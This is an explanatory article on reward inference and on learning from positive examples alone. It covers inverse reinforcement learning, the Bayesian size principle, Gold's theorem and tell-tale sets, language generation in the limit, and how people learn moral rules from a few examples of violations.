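# Inferring a reward function from demonstrations and preferences, without explicit corrections

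## Rewards, examples and nested hypotheses

Reward inference, or reward learning, is the problem of working out what a person wants from evidence about their choices. The evidence may be a recording of what the person did, a judgement that one option is better than another, or something less direct. Roboticists face this problem when a machine has to take over a task that is hard to write down as a formula, and economists face it when they estimate consumers' preferences from purchases. Often the learner sees only what someone chose, and nobody tells it when it has drawn the wrong conclusion.

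Take a household robot that watches its owner carry a cup from the kitchen table to the sink. She walks around the rug, follows the counter and puts the cup down. The next morning she does exactly the same. The robot now has to take over the job, and it must settle what the job is. Here are five candidates, from very narrow to very broad:

1. Carry the cup to the sink along exactly this path, tile for tile.
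2. Carry the cup to the sink by any path that stays off the rug.
3. Carry the cup to the sink by any path.
4. Get the cup off the table.
5. Do anything at all.

All five candidates fit both mornings, and would still fit if she repeated the walk for a year. But they allow very different behavior. Under candidate 3 the robot may roll its dirty wheels across the rug, and under candidate 4 it may drop the cup in the bin.

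### The basic terms

Most work on the problem describes the world as a Markov decision process. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands and what it holds. An *action* is something the agent can do there, and the *transitions* give the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. A *reward function* gives a number to each situation, action or outcome, and a higher number means more wanted. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, including states the agent may never reach. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists estimate preferences, define the value of a policy π as the discounted reward it earns on average:

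V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + β·r(s₁, a₁) + β²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, r is the reward function, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible value. In reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the task is to find a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring the reward from behaviour.

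A *demonstration* is a record of the actions of someone the learner assumes is pursuing the hidden reward, well or badly. It reveals the person's policy only in the states they visited. A *comparison* is a judgement that one of two options is better than the other. A *hypothesis* is a candidate answer, such as any of the five in the kitchen. *Positive evidence* consists of examples of what is wanted or allowed, none of them marked as wrong. *Negative evidence* is information that something is unwanted or forbidden, and it is implicit when the learner infers it from what is absent. Comparisons don't fit neatly into either kind of evidence, because the option judged worse may still be acceptable.

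All five candidates fit the examples, so choosing among them requires some other basis. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) uses the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of *inductive bias*, which is any basis for choosing one generalisation over another apart from consistency with the examples. A learner needs some bias, because without one it can only store the examples it has seen and can't generalise to the third morning. The same review points out that not every bias will do, because there is always at least one generalisation that fits the examples but gets every new case wrong.

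A bias can also be hard or soft. With a hard bias, a designer could rule out candidate 5 so that no evidence could bring it back. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recommends a soft bias, which keeps every solution available but prefers some to others.

### Too narrow and too broad

The five candidates are *nested*, meaning that each one permits everything the previous one permits, and more. Suppose that candidate 2 is the truth and the owner only cares about the rug. A robot that has guessed candidate 1 will discover its mistake the first morning she takes another way round. But a robot that has guessed candidate 3 won't discover its mistake by watching her, because every path she takes to avoid the rug is also a path to the sink, which candidate 3 permits. Only a path that candidate 3 permits and candidate 2 forbids could expose the error, and she never takes one.

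A positive example can rule out a guess that is too narrow, but never one that is too broad. It may not rule out the narrow guess either. If she sticks to her habits, candidate 1 survives too. This asymmetry holds only when one guess is nested inside the other. "Stay off the rug" and "stay near the window" overlap without nesting, so a walk that avoids the rug on the side far from the window fits the first and rules out the second.

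Researchers studying language encountered this problem early, and it lies behind E. M. Gold's 1967 theorem on what a learner can identify from example sentences. *Identification of Probabilities* (Vitányi and Chater, 2017) illustrates it with a single word. A child who thinks "dog" refers to any animal will hear people call dogs "dog" for years, and every use will fit the mistaken meaning. The child might become suspicious because nobody ever calls a cat or a mouse a "dog". This is implicit negative evidence, but Vitányi and Chater caution that it is limited. A category can apply in endlessly many situations and the child has met almost none of them, so most absences mean nothing. The learner needs some way to tell which absences suggest a mistake.

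### A reward as a set of acceptable behaviours

Nesting is a relation between sets, so applying it to reward functions, which are tables of numbers, requires linking each one to the set of behaviours that are good enough under it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a "set of acceptable policies" and gives two ways for a reward to express it. In the exact version, every acceptable policy is optimal and every other policy has strictly lower value. In the tolerant version, the acceptable policies only have to come within some margin ε of the best value, as long as they all beat the unacceptable ones.

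Under this reading, the kitchen candidates can be written as rewards. Without discounting or a time limit, a reward of 1 for delivering the cup to the sink makes every path to the sink optimal. If each step on the rug also carries a penalty, only the paths that avoid the rug are optimal. A reward of zero for everything gives every policy a value of zero, so every policy is optimal. This total indifference is the broadest hypothesis, and it fits every possible demonstration. A larger margin ε also broadens a hypothesis, without changing the reward. The learner needs some margin because real demonstrators are rarely optimal.

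The translation is imperfect because some sets correspond to no reward. Suppose the way to the sink has two forks, and the branches of the first meet again before the second. One morning the owner goes left and then right, and the next morning right and then left. A learner might guess that she wants one turn of each kind. No reward that depends only on the present state and action can make those two routes optimal and exclude left-left and right-right. The value of a route here is the sum of what its two turns earn, so the two mixed routes together earn exactly as much as the two uniform ones. If both mixed routes reach some threshold, at least one uniform route does too, so accepting near-optimal routes doesn't let a reward express the guess either. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the general condition for exact optimality: a set of policies is the optimal set of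 some reward only if it can be described by listing the permitted actions in each state and allowing every combination.

A learner that observes two routes must therefore accept all four as optimal, even before it applies any preference for broad or narrow hypotheses. Choosing to explain behaviour by a reward is already an inductive bias, and here it acts as a hard constraint.

Replacing a reward with a set of acceptable policies also discards information about how the unacceptable policies compare with each other. Abel and colleagues use a small grid world with a goal square and a fire square. Walking straight into the fire and standing still forever are both unacceptable there, but walking into the fire is much worse. A reward can record that difference, and comparisons between two bad options provide evidence about it.

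### Small, simple and probable

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a bias with data. For a hypothesis h and examples X it reads

P(h | X) ∝ P(X | h) × P(h).

The *prior* P(h) is how plausible hypothesis h was before the learner saw any examples, and it reflects the learner's expectations about what people tend to want. The *likelihood* P(X | h) is how probable the examples X would be if h were true. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all hypotheses add up to 1, is the *posterior*.

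If the likelihood depends only on whether the examples fit, the five kitchen candidates keep their prior proportions no matter how many examples the learner sees. But if the learner assumes that the examples are random draws from the true hypothesis, a broad hypothesis spreads its probability over more possibilities and makes each one less likely. Small hypotheses then gain probability with every example they fit, an effect known as the size principle. Positive examples can make an overly broad hypothesis very improbable, but they still cannot refute it.

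It is tempting to conclude that a good learner prefers small hypotheses, or simple ones, and that these come to the same thing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (2020) does treat them as the same, and equates the size principle with Occam's razor on the ground that the preferred hypotheses are the simplest. A case from the number game, a psychological task in which people see a few numbers and judge which others belong with them, shows why that is wrong. The examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. Suppose that a learner gives a prior of 1/2 to "even numbers" and 1/100 to "powers of two", and shares 1/10 equally among all lists of exactly four numbers up to 100, of which there are about 3.9 million. (These priors are only for illustration. The sizes of the two rules, 50 and 7 members, are those in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025).)

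| Hypothesis | Size | Prior | Chance of these four draws | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 1 in 39 million | 1 in 256 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Powers of two | 7 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,401 | 1 in 240,000 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 6.25 million | 1 in 12.5 million |

A bias towards small hypotheses favours the bare list, while a bias towards simple ones favours the even numbers, which have the shortest rule of the three. The most probable hypothesis is "powers of two", by about 52 to 1 over the even numbers. After the single example 16, the even numbers would still have led by 7 to 1, so the most probable hypothesis can change as examples arrive, while the smallest and simplest of these three stay the same. Human judgements look much like the second-to-last row. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) reports that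 after these four examples people are almost certain about powers of two, give 24 some chance, and almost rule out 23.

"Simple" can describe either a rule alone or the full encoding of the data using that rule, and the two are easily confused. According to *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013), a child can recover from overgeneral rules by favouring the simplest encoding of the language it hears. This encoding includes both the rule and the sentences written out with its help, so a rule that is too broad wastes code on sentences nobody says. If each extra bit in a rule halves its prior, the hypothesis with the shortest total encoding is also the most probable. Favouring the shortest rule alone is a different preference, and a dangerous one when inferring rewards, because no reward function is shorter to write down than one that is zero everywhere. *Benign interpolation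 and Occam's razor* (2026) makes a related criticism of explanations of why neural networks generalise: finding that a learner favours simple models does not explain why that preference is good.

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compares people's answers in the number game with those of GPT-o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. Given one number, people extended the concept to nearby numbers and multiples, while GPT-o1-mini mostly kept to the number itself. Among the simplified variants of the paper's Bayesian model, the one that fitted GPT-o1-mini best and people worst had no prior and only maximised the likelihood. When the likelihood depends on a set's size and the hypotheses include single numbers, this means choosing the smallest set that fits the examples.

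A learner need not settle on one hypothesis. The value learning entry on LessWrong, an online forum, describes a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey that an artificial agent should hold a pool of possible utility functions, weight each by its probability given the agent's history, and act on the weighted average. In the kitchen, a robot that finds candidates 2 and 3 equally likely will go around the rug, since crossing it loses a lot of reward under one and the detour loses almost none under the other. The all-zero reward no longer affects the choice, because it adds the same amount to every option. The average cannot protect a rug that appears in none of the hypotheses.

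### Why infer a reward at all

The robot could instead use *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each state without inferring what the actions are for. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate the drawback with a robot that learns to drive across a city from an expert's routes. A cloned policy can learn to turn right at a particular intersection and then fail at one the expert never visited. A robot that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics it was trained on, whereas a reward can in principle carry over to new ones.

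Economists also infer rewards to predict what people would do under conditions that have never existed. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Gillingham and colleagues of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world. The tax has hardly varied, so there was no past behaviour under other rates to copy. The researchers instead estimated what car owners want and then simulated other taxes. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol left most citizens better off, increased revenue and cut emissions.

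These advantages depend on having the right reward, or one close enough, but many rewards fit the same behaviour. An error that had no effect in the demonstrations can have a large effect after the move to a new kitchen. Three questions apply to any learner in this position, such as a child acquiring a grammar or a language model in fine-tuning. What would even unlimited data of this kind leave open? What replaces the negative evidence that nobody supplies? Does the learner's bias towards small, simple or probable hypotheses bring it nearer the truth or take it further away?

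In the kitchen example, the robot can't tell from the recordings alone whether it should avoid the rug. But its owner walked around the rug even though the way across was shorter. If the robot assumes that she doesn't walk further than she has to, her detour is evidence against crossing, though only as strong as that assumption.

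## Gold's language learner and the limits of positive examples

With only five candidates in the kitchen, the robot can fairly safely start with the narrowest and move to a broader one only when its owner does something its current guess forbids. In 1967 E. M. Gold proved that no strategy works if there are infinitely many candidates, each nested inside the next, and one more that covers them all. He wrote about languages, but his proof doesn't depend on grammar and holds for any hypotheses that permit some things and forbid others.

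### Identification in the limit

Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. The learner knows which class of languages the target comes from, and it hears an endless sequence of sentences from the target, called a *text*. The sentences may come in any order and repeat, as long as every sentence of the language appears at least once. After each sentence the learner guesses a language, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. It *identifies* the language *in the limit* if, from some point on, every guess is right.

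The learner does not need to know when it has reached that point. Vitányi and Chater compare it to someone given the directions "at the last intersection turn right" who does not know which intersection is the last.

To identify a class of languages, a learner must succeed on every language in it, from every text for that language, however misleading the order of the sentences. This learner has one advantage over the robot, because its text eventually contains every sentence the language permits, while the robot's owner may never walk most of the routes she would accept.

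### Why no learner can identify the whole class

Numbers can stand in for sentences. Let the class consist of the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive integers.

A cautious learner always guesses {1, …, m}, where m is the largest number it has seen. It identifies every finite set, because the largest member eventually appears. But if the target is the infinite set, m keeps growing, so the learner never settles on a guess. A bold learner that always guesses the infinite set identifies that set but none of the finite ones.

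A compromise is to guess the infinite set while new numbers keep arriving, and to fall back on {1, …, m} whenever the last 1,000 examples have included nothing new. This learner treats a long absence as negative evidence. It identifies every finite set, and also the infinite set if the numbers arrive in order. But a text can repeat each number 2,000 times in a row, and then the learner repeatedly abandons the correct guess of the infinite set.

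Every other learner has a similar weakness. For any learner that can settle on the infinite set, the proof constructs a finite set that the learner fails to identify.

1. Suppose that a learner identifies the infinite set from every text. Then there is some finite list of numbers that locks its guess: after this list it guesses the infinite set, and no further positive integers would ever make it guess anything else.
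2. To see why, suppose there were no such list. Then whatever the learner had seen so far, some continuation would lead it to a different guess. Give it such a continuation, then the number 1, then another such continuation, then the number 2, and so on. Every positive integer appears, so this is a text for the infinite set, yet the learner guesses wrongly infinitely often. That contradicts the assumption in step 1.
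3. Take a list that locks the guess and call its largest number m. After the list, present 1, 2, …, m over and over.
4. This is a text for {1, …, m}, since it contains all of those numbers and no others. But the learner goes on guessing the infinite set for ever, so it fails on {1, …, m}.

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, runs the argument in the other direction. He gives the learner examples of the smallest language until it settles on that language, then examples of the next, and so on up the chain. A learner that follows correctly at every stage changes its guess infinitely often, on a text for the union of all the languages. His version needs only an endless chain of nested languages and their union. Gold's own theorem covers any class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. Two standard families of formal languages, the regular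 and the context-free, meet this condition.

Johnson wrote his paper because cognitive scientists had often misread the theorem. The difficulty of learning a class of languages comes entirely from how the languages overlap, but some believed the theorem made individual languages unlearnable because of their complexity. Any single language is trivially learnable by a learner that always guesses it. An infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence is also easy to learn, because one example identifies the language.

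Others dismissed the theorem, arguing that children, unlike Gold's learner, have biases. Johnson replies that the proof covers every possible learner, biased or not. A soft bias towards small or simple languages can therefore change which language in the class the learner fails on, but it can't prevent the failure. Only a hard bias, which removes languages from the class, can prevent it.

Labelled negative examples also remove the obstacle. Gold considered a learner that eventually receives every possible sentence, each labelled as in the language or not. In the number example, this learner can guess the infinite set until it receives a number labelled "no". It then guesses {1, …, k − 1}, where k is the smallest number labelled "no" so far. If the target is {1, …, n}, the number n + 1 eventually arrives, and the guess is correct from then on. More generally, the learner can work through a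 list of candidates and keep the first that fits all the labels so far, because every wrong candidate differs from the target on some sentence. Without negative labels, it would never move past a candidate that contained the whole target and more.

### Tell-tale sets

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out which classes of languages a learner can identify from positive examples alone. Each language L in the class must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set T of sentences from L such that no other language in the class contains all of T and lies entirely inside L. Once the learner has heard all of T, it can guess L without risk that the target is a narrower language inside L.

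In the number example, {1, …, n} has the tell-tale {n}, because all the smaller sets stop before n. The infinite set has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers has a largest member m, and {1, …, m} contains all of them but is smaller than the infinite set. The class becomes identifiable if the infinite set is removed or the finite sets stop at some limit. If the largest finite set is {1, …, 1000}, then {1001} is a tell-tale for the infinite set.

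A learner can use this condition to find the target language, at least if it has unlimited computing power. It goes through a list of the languages and guesses the first one that fits the examples and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. A wrong language earlier on the list can't block it permanently. If that language lacks a sentence of the target, the sentence will eventually appear and rule it out. If it contains the whole target and more, its tell-tale includes a sentence outside the target, which never appears, so the learner never guesses that language. The learner makes up for the missing negative evidence by requiring specific positive evidence before it accepts a broad hypothesis.

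*Finite thickness* is a simpler condition that guarantees tell-tales. A class has it if every sentence belongs to only finitely many of its languages. For example, the class containing the set of multiples of each positive integer has finite thickness, and the number 12 belongs to six of its sets. A tell-tale for a language L consists of any sentence of L, plus one sentence of L missing from each language in the class that contains the first sentence and is a proper subset of L. Finite thickness is not necessary for identifiability, since the sets {1, …, n} without the infinite set are identifiable even though the number 1 belongs to all of them.

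### The subset principle

In the 1980s the computational linguist Robert Berwick proposed a cautious rule of this kind for how children acquire syntax. Under his *subset principle*, a child guesses the smallest language that fits the sentences heard so far, meaning one that contains no other fitting language. If the guess is wrong, the child can correct it after hearing a sentence that doesn't fit.

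The principle works well for sets of multiples. After 12 and 18, the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6 all fit, and the learner guesses the multiples of 6 because that set is the smallest. If the next example is 20, the learner switches to the multiples of 2. It always guesses the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen, and on any text for a set in this class it eventually settles on the right set.

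But a smallest fitting hypothesis may not exist. If the hypotheses are the sets that contain 0 and every integer from n upwards, one set for each positive n, a learner that has seen only 0 can always find a smaller set that fits. Several hypotheses may also fit without any smaller one inside them, such as "stay near the window" and "stay off the rug", which overlap without either containing the other. The principle doesn't determine which to choose, but this is less serious, because a complete text would eventually include an example that rules out the wrong one.

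Choosing the smallest hypothesis can fail even when that hypothesis is unique. In Gold's class it is always {1, …, m}, so the learner that follows this principle is the cautious learner, which never settles on the infinite set. If the class contains every finite list of sentences, the smallest hypothesis is always the list of sentences heard so far, and the learner never generalises. The principle also relies on a complete text, so a robot whose owner never varies her walk would keep to exactly that walk forever.

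Another drawback of caution is that a computable learner can identify some classes only if it sometimes risks guessing too broad a language. The risk arises when the learner's procedure lists the members of a tell-tale one by one but never indicates that the list is complete, so the learner may guess the language before it has the whole tell-tale.

### Sentences with stable probabilities

The misleading texts in Gold's proof depend on someone choosing sentences to defeat the learner. In 1969 James Horning studied learning from sentences drawn independently at random, with a fixed probability for each sentence in the language and zero for any other. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (Clark, 2001), a thesis on how computers can learn grammar from raw text, gives a general version of the proof.

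Suppose that in the infinite set the number k has probability 1/2ᵏ. The number 5 then turns up about once in 32 draws, and the chance of not seeing it in 200 draws is less than 1 in 500. Its absence after 200 draws is therefore good evidence that the target doesn't contain it. The number 30 has a probability of about one in a billion, so its absence after 200 draws is almost no evidence. A learner that knows these probabilities can judge how much each absence tells it about the target.

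In general, if the rarest of the first n sentences in a language has probability p, the chance that one of them is still missing after m draws is at most n(1 − p)ᵐ. The learner waits until this chance is below 1/2ⁿ for each of the first n languages on its list. Then it treats any of the first n possible sentences that are still missing as forbidden, and guesses the first language that agrees. As n grows, the chances of being misled add up to no more than 1, so with probability one the learner is misled only finitely often, even though texts that would mislead it infinitely often still exist.

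Independence is unrealistic, since in conversation one sentence depends on the last. Clark shows that the result still holds if the source is merely stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistics don't drift and that the frequency of each sentence settles at its probability. A source that picked one sentence at random and repeated it forever would not be ergodic, and nobody could learn a language from it.

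A stronger assumption is that the learner knows something about the probabilities. In 1988 Angluin showed that random sampling gives no advantage over Gold's worst case if the probabilities can be anything. But the learner succeeds if the true probabilities belong to a known list that it can compute to any accuracy. Vitányi and Chater later extended this to a broader range of lists, though no such method covers every computable distribution. They had claimed a stronger result in an earlier version of their paper, until a reply proved it impossible.

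### A preference for short encodings

Nick Chater, Paul Vitányi and colleagues drop the assumption of independence. They assume only that some computable process, with access to random coin flips, produces the sentences. Their learner predicts what comes next by combining all programs that could have produced the sentences so far. It gives a program of length l the weight 1/2ˡ, so shorter programs count more.

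*Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* reviews what this learner can achieve. Let Δⱼ be the total probability it assigns to ungrammatical words at position j, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that implements the true process. Then the expected values satisfy

E[Δ₁] + E[Δ₂] + E[Δ₃] + … ≤ K / ln 2.

If the shortest program were 1,000 bits long, the total would stay below 1,443 however long the learner listened, so its overgeneralisations must become rarer. A similar bound limits how often the learner badly underestimates the probability of the actual next word. These results don't contradict Gold's theorem, because they assume more about the source and require only good predictions, not the right grammar. No one can build this learner, because its predictions are uncomputable.

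The same preference applies to a single rule. English speakers say "He's taller than she is" but not "He is taller than she's". Suppose a grammar that forbids the second contraction takes an extra 30 bits to state, and a grammar without the restriction assigns the contraction a probability of one half. By the size principle, measured here in bits, each uncontracted sentence then takes one more bit to encode under the grammar without the restriction. After 30 such sentences, the bits saved equal the extra length of the restricted grammar.

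In 2010, Hsu and Chater made estimates of this kind for restrictions that many linguists had considered unlearnable, using collections of adult speech and writing to approximate what a child hears. The estimated exposure needed ranged from a few months to more than a lifetime. In a study the following year, 200 native speakers judged sentences containing 15 such constructions. The speakers distinguished the correct form from the incorrect one more sharply when the restriction was estimated to be faster to learn, with a correlation of 0.67. That fits the theory, but 15 constructions are only modest evidence. If a restriction would take more than a lifetime to learn this way, speakers who follow it must have some other basis for doing so.

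### What the theorem implies about children

Children seem to learn their first language with little or no correction. People often argue from Gold's theorem that children must therefore be born knowing which languages are possible. Clark rejects this argument, partly because the class of languages a child could acquire doesn't include every finite language. Some finite languages, for example, have no sentence shorter than the number of atoms in the universe. Every version of Gold's proof needs an endless series of increasingly complex languages, but a human brain can support only so much complexity.

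He also considers Gold's standard of success too strict. Under it, the learner must identify the exact language from every text, whereas real children don't all arrive at the same grammar and adults disagree about unusual sentences. To argue that knowledge of what is forbidden need not be innate, he borrows an example from the linguist Bart Geurts. Most people know there are no three-legged animals, although few have been told so, and nobody concludes that this knowledge is innate.

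Clark accepts that children, like all learners, have an inductive bias, but he denies that this bias must be knowledge about language. It may reflect the limits of the learning device, just as a computer program has limits that it doesn't represent anywhere.

This is a good reply to the claim that Gold's theorem proves innate knowledge, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. If the finite sets in the number example stopped at {1, …, 1,000,000}, the theorem would no longer apply, but a learner that waited for a tell-tale still couldn't guess the infinite set until it saw a number above a million. Clark himself sees a more serious objection in the fact that the theorem concerns endless data, while children learn from a limited amount. The dispute there is about how strong a bias children need and whether it is specific to language.

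### Producing new sentences without identifying the language

A speaker can produce correct sentences in a language without knowing exactly which sentences belong to it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, keep Gold's adversarial text but change the task. After each example, the algorithm must produce a sentence of the target language that hasn't appeared yet. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its sentences are valid. Every language must be infinite, since otherwise the algorithm could run out of new sentences.

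Gold's sets {1, …, n} don't qualify, but they do if we add zero and all the negative integers to each one. The candidates are then "all integers up to n" for every positive n, and "all integers". They still form an infinite nested chain together with its union, so no learner can identify them all. Generation is easy, though, because any unseen integer below the largest example belongs to every candidate that fits the examples.

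The basic method is to produce something that all the remaining candidates permit. In the same way, a robot that can't tell whether the rug matters can still take a new route around it. If there are finitely many candidates, this method works after a number of examples that the algorithm can fix in advance, but it may fail if there are infinitely many. For example, Kleinberg and Mullainathan consider candidates that each consist of a sequence of evenly spaced numbers plus an arbitrary finite set of extra numbers. Any finite set of examples might consist entirely of extras, so no new number belongs to every candidate that fits them.

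Their solution modifies the search for a smallest hypothesis. They list the candidates and call one *critical* if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits. If any candidate fits, the first one that does is critical, because no earlier candidate fits. Each critical candidate lies inside every earlier critical candidate.

The target eventually becomes critical and stays critical, because any earlier candidate that doesn't contain the whole target lacks one of its sentences and is ruled out when that sentence arrives. At step t, the algorithm takes a new sentence from the last critical candidate among the first t. Once the first t candidates include the target and the target has become critical, this last candidate is either the target or a subset of it, so the sentence is valid. The algorithm may keep changing candidates forever, but this no longer causes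 errors. The method works for every countable list of infinite languages.

### Validity and breadth

The algorithm may, however, produce only a narrow part of the language. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) attributes this to the method's conservative strategy, which keeps moving to more restrictive sets because it can't identify the target. Narrowness is a defect in a language generator, though it may be welcome where mistakes are dangerous, and proposals for "conservative concepts" in AI safety aim for it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare invalid sentences to a language model's hallucinations, and a shrinking range of output to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They left open whether every valid generator must give up breadth.

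The first answers were mostly negative. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, and independently Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, proved that for some collections no generator can be both valid and broad in the senses they defined. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) concluded that the conflict was inherent under every definition of breadth in that earlier work. But these definitions were demanding, and according to *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026), many proposed measures of coverage are so strong that satisfying them amounts to identifying the language, or nearly so.

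Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, require only a share of the language. In the notation of *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), O is the set of sentences the algorithm ever produces and K is the target, with its sentences in a fixed order. The *lower density* of O in K is

lim inf (n → ∞) |O ∩ {first n sentences of K}| / n.

Density measures how much of a language an algorithm generates. It is roughly the lowest share of the language's first n sentences that keeps recurring as n grows. Earlier algorithms could have a density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm whose density is always positive, and *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) gives its guaranteed density as at least 1/8.

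Later work raised the guarantee to 1/2. No algorithm can guarantee more, because an adversary can usually present the earliest sentence that neither side has produced yet, leaving the generator only about half of the sentences. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) therefore describes validity and breadth as compatible on this measure. But the measure always counts from the beginning of the list, so it can miss gaps further along. When the same paper measures breadth locally, the two conflict again. For some collections, every generator that eventually stops making mistakes must produce almost none of the sentences in arbitrarily long stretches of the language, even if it covers half of the language overall.

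## How people learn moral rules from a few violations

Horning's learner can count a missing sentence as evidence because it has a rough estimate of how often the sentence should appear. Children learning moral rules have less information. A parent tells a child not to take another child's biscuit, but rarely says whether it would also be wrong to let somebody else take it. Yet most people grow up to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful omission. They also judge harm more severely when it is a means to an end than when it is a side effect.

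Nativists, as Lopez summarises their view in *Learning Moral Rules* (2018), hold that these distinctions are too abstract for a child to learn from instruction, so people must be born with a moral grammar, by analogy with Noam Chomsky's theory of language. In 2016, Lopez, the philosopher Shaun Nichols and three colleagues argued, using the size principle, that ordinary statistical learning is enough to acquire these distinctions.

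### Why small hypotheses gain

Suppose that a hypothesis contains k items and that each example is a random draw from it, with every item equally likely. Any particular item then has probability 1/k, and any particular sequence of n independent draws has probability (1/k)ⁿ. If a larger hypothesis with K items also contains all the examples, the examples favour the smaller one by a factor of

(1/k)ⁿ ÷ (1/K)ⁿ = (K/k)ⁿ.

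*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with a game played over the phone. A friend has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it repeatedly, and you have to guess which die it is. If she rolls five times and never gets more than 6, the six-sided die is (10/6)⁵, or about 13, times as likely as the ten-sided one. After twelve such rolls, it is about 459 times as likely.

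The six-sided die is now the best guess. But if she owns one die of each size, its probability after five rolls is only 52%, because the seven-sided die would produce the same rolls nearly half as often.

### From dice to words

In 2007 the psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum tested the principle on word learning. As Lopez describes it, children aged three and four who heard a new word applied to one Dalmatian extended it to dogs in general, but when they heard it applied to three Dalmatians, they extended it only to Dalmatians. If the word meant "dog", the three examples would probably include other breeds, so three Dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence.

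If "dog" starts with a higher prior than "Dalmatian", it can remain the more probable meaning of a new word after one Dalmatian is given as an example, but not after three. The same reversal occurred in the number game, where "even numbers" was the most probable hypothesis after one example and "powers of two" was the most probable after four.

Later experiments gave conflicting results about how robust the effect is. In 2011 John Spencer and colleagues found it only when learners saw the three examples at the same time, not one after another. In 2018 Molly Lewis and Michael Frank ran 12 experiments with 600 participants and reproduced both results. They concluded that the order of the trials, rather than the timing of the examples, explained the difference.

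Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, looked for the principle in judgements of similarity. They modelled the similarity of two objects as the sum of the weights of their shared features. If a feature works like a hypothesis about which objects belong together, its weight should be inversely proportional to the number of objects that have it, so a rare shared feature should count for more than a common one.

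In 15 categories of words, such as birds and tools, the average correlation between the size of a feature and its weight (both on a logarithmic scale) was −0.43. It was −0.63 across 17 smaller datasets and about −0.42 across five sets of photographs, where the features came from an image-recognition network. The correlation was negative in all but one of the 37 datasets, but its strength was much less consistent. One of the smaller datasets has a correlation of −1, but it has only two features, and two points always lie on a line. The slopes also varied widely between nearly identical datasets, and Peterson and Griffiths found no explanation.

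These correlations don't show that people treat examples as random draws. Navarro and Perfors showed in 2010 that the same inverse relation can arise in a learner who simply looks for features shared only by items that resemble each other.

### Rules against doing and rules against allowing

A narrow moral rule might forbid people only to bring about some outcome, while a wider one also forbids them to let it happen. Every violation of the narrow rule also violates the wide one. If all the violations a child hears about are acts, they fit both rules, but by the size principle they are stronger evidence for the narrow one. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed this as an explanation of why people distinguish doing from allowing. They argue that the size principle can explain how children would settle on rules narrower than utilitarian ones from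 "scant and equivocal evidence".

The same reasoning applies to intentions. In May's example, someone might make a classmate cry on purpose to create a diversion, or set off the fire alarm knowing that the noise will upset her. A rule against intentionally making someone cry forbids only the first act, while a rule against knowingly doing so forbids both. Examples of only intentional violations therefore favour the narrower rule.

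In the kitchen example, each hypothesis was a set of permitted behaviours, so the smallest one permitted least. A child learning moral rules is looking for the set of violations, so the smallest hypothesis forbids least. Labelled violations are positive examples of that set, and the missing negative evidence would be someone saying that an act breaks no rule. A preference for small hypotheses therefore makes the child permissive, although it makes the robot timid. Berwick's subset principle would also make the child permissive.

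*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post by someone who read the paper before its publication, describes the experiments. Participants saw examples of violations in which a person's action caused some outcome, and then judged new cases. They extended the rule to other acts that caused similar outcomes, but not to failures to prevent the outcome. Participants treated such omissions as violations only if the training examples had included some.

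That result fits the size principle, but the principle doesn't fully explain why participants needed so little evidence. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 study inferred the narrow rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. If the wide rule covers twice as many cases, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so participants probably expected a narrow rule before they saw the example.

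A nativist could say that this expectation is innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it from earlier rules. Most of the rules people meet forbid acts, so people form an *overhypothesis*, a general belief about what rules are like, and apply it to the next rule. Nelson Goodman introduced the idea in 1955. For example, someone who has opened ten bags of marbles and found only one colour in each will guess the colour of all the marbles in a new bag after seeing one. Both explanations make the same prediction about the single example, but their predictions should differ for people who have learned mostly rules of the other kind. If the expectation is learned, those people should start to interpret new rules broadly.

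### Whom a rule applies to

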